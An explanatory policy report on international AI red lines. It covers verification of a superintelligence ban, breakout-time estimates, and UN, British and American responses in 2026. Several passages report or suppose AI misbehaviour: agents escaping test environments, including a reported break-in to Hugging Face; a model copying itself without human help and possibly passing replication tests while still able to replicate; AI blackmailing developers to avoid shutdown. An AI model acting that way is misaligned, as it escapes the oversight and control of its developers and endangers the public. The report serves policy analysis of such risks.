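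Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, lists 28 mechanisms that could help check compliance with its restrictions on research. Eight target secret projects, twelve target organisations that have declared themselves, and five target the use of known chips. The other three would stop dangerous models and methods from spreading.

A ban on all new training would be the easiest of these rules to check on known chips, since inspectors would only have to distinguish training from serving existing models. Most realistic rules would be narrower, which would make them harder to check. For training that remains legal, inspectors could review the code and stop any run that uses an important new method. This would prevent a secret laboratory that found a better algorithm from using it on the world's largest clusters. Improvements in training data would be harder to spot, because nobody can reliably confirm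 which data went into a model and there is no agreed definition of a forbidden improvement.

Small experiments are the hardest to detect. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop. The draft would leave clusters of up to 16 unmonitored. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, and he considers secret data centres the most difficult problem.

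Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI research. Scher would offer them rewards and asylum for reporting secret projects, and cites an American financial regulator that has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. Declared laboratories could have resident auditors, as American nuclear power plants have had since 1978, and software that scans their code and reports nothing except possible violations. He guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier research to 1–10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

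These measures work better while AI research still needs people. A secret project today needs experts as well as chips, and any of those experts could report it. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project will need only chips. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research, so governments may not be able to rely on human witnesses for long.

### One complaint, from suspicion to response

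The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines would divide enforcement among three levels: a treaty, national regulators and an international technical body. The technical body would also write common audit procedures, perhaps with help from the existing network of government AI safety institutes. This arrangement would work for a company that breaks the law of a cooperative state, but the proposal lists no penalty for a government that breaks the treaty.

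MIRI's draft has a procedure for handling suspected violations. Suppose an imaginary country, Ruritania, has joined it, and the members have added the Beijing statement's red line on self-replication. A neighbour suspects two violations. Satellite pictures show a warehouse that has far more cooling equipment than it should need and may contain 10,000 undeclared H100 chips. An engineer has also reported that a model at one of Ruritania's declared laboratories can copy itself without human help.

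The neighbour sends both complaints to Ruritania, which has 36 hours to acknowledge them and five days to explain. Ruritania replies that the warehouse stores frozen fish and that the model has failed every replication test. A visitor can check the claim about the warehouse by looking inside, but the model could have failed every test and still be able to replicate.

If the neighbour is not satisfied, it can ask for a challenge inspection. The agreement's executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China, must approve it unanimously. Ruritania then has 24 hours to admit inspectors whom both it and its neighbour have accepted, and officials may search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. The unanimity rule lets either power block an inspection of its own territory. To compensate, the draft lets both powers use their own intelligence services to verify compliance.

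That arrangement would be fairly conventional. An Uppsala University study of past treaties (2026) found that agreements between two countries use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. For a wider AI treaty, the study suggests a hybrid system with three layers of inspection.

The inspectors could settle the warehouse complaint in an afternoon by counting the chips, because more than 16 H100s at an undeclared site is a violation whatever they were used for. At the laboratory, they first have to establish that they have the right model, and then try to make it copy itself. If it succeeds, that proves the violation, although Ruritania may dispute what counts as human assistance. If it fails, the neighbour can reasonably ask for a longer test with better tools, and there is no natural point at which to stop testing.

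When findings are unclear, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe steps: requests for clarification, focused investigations, more intrusive checks on the suspect activity, a temporary shutdown of the cluster, and partial penalties. A government that refuses to cooperate could be presumed guilty, as in nuclear inspections. They also suggest that the treaty could require governments to report violations at home, as a way to tell a rogue company from a guilty government. A government that should have noticed 10,000 chips but reported nothing would itself come under suspicion.

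If the council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, require Ruritania to give up hardware or call for sanctions. The draft mentions trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans, followed by an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft would let members sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and when they would stop, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. The record of milder measures is mixed. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its weapons through years of UN sanctions.

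Inspectors can remove the chips from the warehouse and count them again afterwards. There is no such remedy for the self-copying model, because hidden or published copies could survive a deletion. Punishing Ruritania might still deter others.

### Breakout time

A response also has to arrive before the violator succeeds. Breakout time is how long a violator needs between openly breaking an agreement and reaching the forbidden result. For a training run, it is roughly the computation required divided by the speed of the available chips:

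breakout time = *C* ÷ (*N* × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second)

*C* is the number of operations needed, *N* is the number of H100s, and the last figure is an H100's speed at 40% efficiency. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take, so the columns below are only guesses to show the scale.

| H100s available | If it takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations | If it takes 10<sup>27</sup> | If it takes 10<sup>28</sup> |
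|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |

Suppose the council takes a week to approve an inspection and the inspectors take two days. With five days for Ruritania's explanation and one for access, 15 days pass before anyone can decide on a response. Cutting off the power at that point would be quick enough in most of these cases, but sanctions usually take months to hurt. The draft's ban on training begins at only 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which 10,000 H100s could perform in about three days, so Ruritania could violate it before its first explanation was due.

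If a ban forbids an AI ability itself, the violator has already reached the forbidden result by the time a test reveals that ability. The time left to respond is however long it takes someone to use or copy the model, and inspectors cannot calculate that from the number of chips.

Breakout time can also shrink while everyone obeys the rules. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two rivals who have agreed to pause, and finds that a country's lead in visible AI abilities poorly predicts how long it would have to respond to a secret advance. If Ruritania legally expanded from 100,000 chips to a million to serve existing models, its breakout time would fall by 90% even though its best model had not improved. Better algorithms would shorten it further. MIRI's draft allows the council to cap chip production for this reason. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation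 of Artificial Superintelligence*, dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but the world would lose the benefits of today's AI.

States can also leave a treaty openly. Finke compares notice periods with construction times, and reports that the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took about four months. A four-month notice period would be relatively short, at the 28th percentile of 86 past agreements. The draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must surrender or disable its large clusters. A state that wanted to build a superintelligence would have little reason to agree to that.

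The design of the agreement also affects how countries can respond to a violation. Governments could build chips that block forbidden work, or could only monitor what the chips do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that monitoring alone would probably be more stable, because if one side is caught cheating, the other can resume its own development at once, without first having to unlock its chips. This is a good argument if each country mainly fears falling behind, but a poor one if the danger is a system that nobody can control, because a second country racing to build such a system makes it more likely that one gets built.

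### Cheating, outsiders and concentrated power

The most common objection is that rivals will cheat. MIRI replies that a large secret project would be hard to hide from supplier audits, satellites, power analysis, inspections and informants all at once. That is plausible for a project with 100,000 chips, but much less so for one with 50. The two sides are often talking about projects of different sizes. Whether the small ones matter depends on how well research restrictions slow algorithmic progress.

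No verification system will catch every violation, so governments have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept. An article in War on the Rocks describes the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, in which Washington and Moscow could not agree on the number of inspections. Each side had chosen its number through a political judgement about acceptable uncertainty, not a seismologist's calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required intrusive inspections. An AI treaty could likewise exempt small experiments, but the exemption would become more dangerous each year as small experiments achieved more.

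Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could hold a fixed limit indefinitely, since chips and algorithms keep improving. They would use verification to keep watch on the most advanced systems while societies prepare defences against them. MIRI's draft aims to stop the improvement in chips and algorithms, because MIRI thinks some AI-enabled attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, will be too hard to defend against. A government that agrees with Baker and colleagues can therefore tolerate more undetected violations than a government that agrees with MIRI.

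A second objection is that countries outside the agreement will continue development. The draft agrees that this would defeat a partial halt. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that an agreement between only the United States and China might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. It expects the two governments to bring in nearly every other country by offering members access to chips and denying it to countries that refuse. This should work for as long as few countries can make advanced chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had similar advantages, but India, Pakistan and Israel still built nuclear weapons outside it, and one such exception would be enough to defeat a superintelligence ban.

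Verification could itself threaten civil liberties. Inspectors would track chips, read laboratories' code and question researchers. Scher also lists monitoring software on employees' computers, sting operations and lie detectors. He warns that governments could misuse some of these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He would still fund research into better lie detection, but Baker and colleagues refuse to recommend it because the technology is so easy to abuse.

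The proposed safeguards are to monitor only large clusters, to have inspectors' computers release as little information as possible, and to require several parties' consent before anyone can switch off another country's chips. These measures would protect most people who own a computer. They would protect researchers less, because the draft's research restrictions would bring researchers' ideas and conversations under scrutiny.

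The draft concedes that governments could abuse parts of its plan, but argues that the present course is worse, because a group of one to ten people might be the first to control a superintelligence, with hardly any public oversight. That argument should persuade anyone who expects superintelligence soon. For anyone who thinks it is distant or impossible, the surveillance would be a definite harm with no real danger to justify it. The plan would also concentrate power, since everyone else would live under limits that only the United States and China could relax.

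## How governments have answered the calls

A prime minister who tells a committee that humans must stay in control of AI has accepted a red line in some sense, but so has a state that lets foreign inspectors into its laboratories. A scale with five levels separates such acts:

1. Endorsed in speech: a leader or minister supports a line.
2. Named in a declaration: governments mention the line in a text they have agreed.
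3. Defined in a text: the wording is precise enough for someone to test a case against it.
4. Binding: anyone who crosses the line faces legal consequences.
5. Verified: somebody other than the suspected party checks.

The Global Call's organisers wanted all five levels reached by the end of 2026. Some red lines had already reached some of them before the campaign began. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation that calls for a ban on AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The recommendation is at the second level and commits governments to little, since several of the 193 closely monitor their own populations. The EU's bans on particular uses of AI are binding, and most have supervisors to check compliance.

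### From Delhi to the General Assembly

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines planned three stages. Governments would endorse a first set of red lines at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. In July, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would meet in Geneva and publish a clear, verifiable list of red lines in its outcome document. By the end of the year, the General Assembly would welcome the list and invite negotiations, or a group of willing states would start them.

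The organisers say they have had contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries. For Delhi, their account of progress lists a workshop they held during the summit, but no endorsement of red lines by the governments that attended. Months after the July meeting in Geneva, UN officials were still asking for the basic decisions, so the meeting probably did not settle a list of red lines.

One of them was Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. On 7 September he urged the countries that host AI development, or are part of its supply chains, to agree on international red lines. "The need for AI governance is widely acknowledged, but where is the action?" he asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Türk considers AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. By that standard,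 the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were already too powerful.

Under Türk's test, inspectors don't have to estimate what a system could do, because the escape has already happened. But an escape depends on the enclosure as well as the model. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, reviewed the summer's incidents for Parliament on the same day in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). He said one agent had exploited an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated environment, but other testers had misconfigured their environments, and the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. He thought standard security measures and monitoring would almost certainly have prevented all the incidents. A company could therefore keep a model legal under Türk's test by improving its enclosure, even if the model was as capable as one that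 had escaped.

World leaders mentioned AI in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly later that month, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). These figures are a better measure of attention than of agreement, since fair access to AI was a prominent theme alongside control of it.

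France used its presidency of the Security Council to convene a ministerial meeting on 23 September, the Council's first specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it spreads expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons. The Council can impose obligations on every UN member, but the United States and China each have a veto, and the Center on International Cooperation reports that they took opposite positions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Global Call's organisers list the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, among the leaders who have supported binding international guardrails, but Kratsios's warning is hard to reconcile with the treaty and inspectorate they propose.

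In November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a "globally inclusive" framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He wanted it to include common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's report on his 24 November speech to the Security Council, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). These are mostly procedures, but he was more specific about weapons. He said that only humans may decide to use nuclear arms and repeated his call for negotiations on a binding agreement about lethal autonomous weapons.

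A year from then is November 2027, about eleven months after the Global Call's deadline. As of 5 December 2026, governments had not reached the international agreement it seeks, and less than four weeks remain, too little time to conclude an enforceable one. A resolution or ministerial statement that only opened negotiations would still count under the organisers' plan. France, which has named AI safety as a priority, chairs the G7 until 31 December, and G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami before Britain takes over the G20 presidency. The United States belongs to both groups. Other countries could go ahead without it, but their agreement would not cover most of the companies building frontier models.

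### The line Washington and Beijing accepted

The campaigners' strongest precedent is from 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is one of the Global Call's ten examples, and the two leading AI powers accepted it despite their rivalry. It is at the second level of the scale. The understanding has no legal force and no inspectors. It also leaves "control" undefined, so an officer with three minutes to approve a launch that an AI system recommends would arguably satisfy it.

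The Global Call's example is also broader than what the presidents accepted. It would forbid governments from delegating launch authority and "critical command-and-control decisions", which could include judging whether a radar signal is an incoming missile. The organisers say the United States and China have already agreed to the whole example, but their own summary of the 2024 understanding mentions only decisions about using the weapons.

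Neither president had to give up much, since leaders of nuclear powers generally want to keep launch decisions for themselves. The understanding also covers how governments use AI, so nobody has to measure what a model can do. Under a superintelligence ban, both countries would have to stop pursuing something their companies are competing to build. The nuclear understanding shows that the two governments can agree on a limit on AI, but it is weak evidence that they would accept a ban on superintelligence.

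The two countries' leaders were much vaguer in 2026. Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, and the Global Call's organisers report that the two discussed the need for guardrails on AI. Xi said at a conference in Shanghai that he believed AI will "always remain under human control", according to *AI Bill* (2026), a report in Stanisland Magazine, a small British culture magazine. Read literally, that is a forecast and does not prohibit anything. The magazine also reports that Trump played down experts' warnings and replied, "We're leading China in AI." By October the two countries had reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents. That description suggests the deal covers how governments respond to accidents and does not prohibit any kind of system.

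The US government has also resisted red lines on its own use of AI. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Department of War that barred the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to operate weapons without human involvement. Both uses are on the Global Call's list. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to remove these limits. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking their companies to keep to the same limits. In this case a supplier was enforcing red lines against a government, which is roughly the reverse of what the campaign intends.

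### Britain declines a ban

British ministers rejected a special rule for superintelligence before anyone had written a bill. In January 2026 peers heard that the definition of superintelligence, and whether anyone could achieve it, were still debated, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Three days later Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government in a Lords debate, defended the policy of regulating most AI "at the point of use" through existing regulators. In her speech, published in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), she called the AI Security Institute's work with companies to test their models "the best way to proceed".

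The summer's incidents did not change that policy at first. In his statement of 7 September, Narayan promised £115 million for work on AI biosecurity and a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He also pointed to new security guidance. When Alex Sobel introduced his bill the next day, the government said that his ban was not the "right approach", although Figueiredo reported that it was exploring narrower measures on national security.

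More than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September. They asked him to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement, starting with a "coalition of the willing". The signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

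Narayan later gave some of the reasoning behind "not the right approach". He wanted a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", and thought Westminster had too much doomerism, according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). He made his fullest argument in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He said that no country can isolate itself from powerful models, because they are openly available. He also recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors to enforce them.

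The first of these arguments is sound, but Sobel's bill partly answers it, because it would require ministers to seek a worldwide ban. The factory example supports the bill at least as well as it supports the government. Four inspectors could do something useful in 1833 because they had a definite rule to enforce, since that year's Factory Act barred most textile mills from employing children under nine. Britain now has an institute with over a hundred technical experts who can test AI models, but it has no law that forbids a model to have any particular ability. Narayan did promise to "legislate wherever necessary". In the same speech he said that the country was entering "the age of super intelligence", although the definition of superintelligence had been in doubt in January.

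Parliament had listed the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November, but MPs appear not to have debated it. Davies (2026), *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, published in the Welsh newspaper Cambrian News on 19 November, described a debate planned for that day as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. It would not have been the first if MPs had discussed Sobel's bill six days earlier. Backbenchers' bills often stall like this. Pinsent Masons notes that they very rarely become law, because they lack government support and parliamentary time.

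The government's tone changed more than its policy. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that he was "drawing a line in the sand" and that humans must remain in control of AI. He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute, which stressed its uncertainty but warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

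The transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published by one of the MPs who questioned him, contains four principles:

- Control: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Transparency: developers disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent verification: outside experts, perhaps working inside the laboratories, check how developers manage risks.
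- AI for good: governments try to get the most benefit from the technology while reducing the dangers.

Only the first principle resembles a red line, and it would need considerable work before anyone could enforce it. As a legal rule, "AI does what we want" would be broken by every incident in Narayan's September statement and by many everyday chatbot mistakes. The principle's second half, about being able to intervene, is more usable and close to the Global Call's example of systems that nobody can switch off. Burnham called the principles the start of a conversation and wants a G20 agreement in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) made human control official policy, which puts it at the first level of the scale, and a G20 declaration would move it to the second.

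### The American ban and its rivals

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill was still only a proposal in late November, when Reason published its criticism. Pinsent Masons had doubted in September that it would get far, since it ran against the pro-AI policy of President Trump and the Republican majority in Congress. Republicans will lose that majority in January 2027 because Democrats won both houses in the November elections, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). But bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs, and Trump could veto it. They may be planning for a later president. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that they want the issue to be a priority for potential Democratic presidential candidates as well as for Congress, and Sanders said candidates have to start talking about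 it now.

The White House chose voluntary procedures. On 29 September Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the president's new name for AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January.

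These commitments provide for outside checks, the highest level of the scale, but they don't forbid any outcome that an auditor could check for. An auditor could confirm that a company has a safety team and follows its own controls, and the company would have met the commitments even if its newest model could copy itself across the internet. The commitments are only promises, so a company that fails an audit doesn't currently break any law. The auditors might still help enforce a later law, because they would already know the companies' systems.

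Three proposals in Congress would go further. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law, and one is only a discussion draft.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Where an outcome matters |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | When the government decides that a model is dangerous enough to block |
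| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | When the government approves or blocks a model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | When the government blocks a model or limits how fast capabilities grow, and when a model's unintended actions harm outsiders |

In all three, companies mainly have to follow procedures, and the outcome matters when an official decides whether a particular model is too dangerous. The SAFE AI Act borrows most from the red lines, because its limit on the growth of capabilities is a limit on what systems can do. The regulator would have to measure that growth and would face all the problems METR has had in doing so. Most of the draft's provisions would not take effect for 18 months. By then, at METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, the tasks that models can complete would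 be 32 times as long.

Schiff's bill is close to the licensing agency that Max Tegmark described in his debate with Dean Ball. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that under a rival text Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A model could therefore be sold while the regulator was undecided, whereas Schiff's bill would keep it off the market until the regulator approved it.

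Campaigners have asked for procedures too. On 16 September a coalition wrote to Senate leaders to demand binding government-set safety standards, compulsory independent audits and no weakening of state laws. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), calls these the minimum for a federal law. It does not ask for a ban on superintelligence, although the signatories included the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the Statement on Superintelligence. Signing the letter is consistent with still supporting a ban, since a regulator with testing powers would help enforce one later. But Congress could pass the rules that the institute endorsed for immediate action without defining superintelligence.

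On the five-level scale, the main acts and proposals stand as follows:

| Act or proposal | Level reached by early December 2026 | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | Named in a declaration | Forbidden uses |
| EU AI Act's prohibitions | Binding, mostly with supervisors | Forbidden uses |
| US–China nuclear understanding, 2024 | Named in a declaration | A forbidden use |
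| Türk's call for red lines | Endorsed in speech, by a UN official | Forbidden behaviour |
| Guterres's request for a framework | Endorsed in speech, by a UN official | Mostly procedures |
| Burnham's four principles | Endorsed in speech | Human control, supported by procedures |
| UK superintelligence bill | None; the government refused to back it | A forbidden system and its precursors |
| Sanders–Casar bill | None; it lapses in January unless Congress passes it | A forbidden system and its precursors |
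| White House accord | Agreed but voluntary, with outside auditors due | Procedures |
| Three US frontier proposals | None; they would be binding | Procedures, with a power to block dangerous models |
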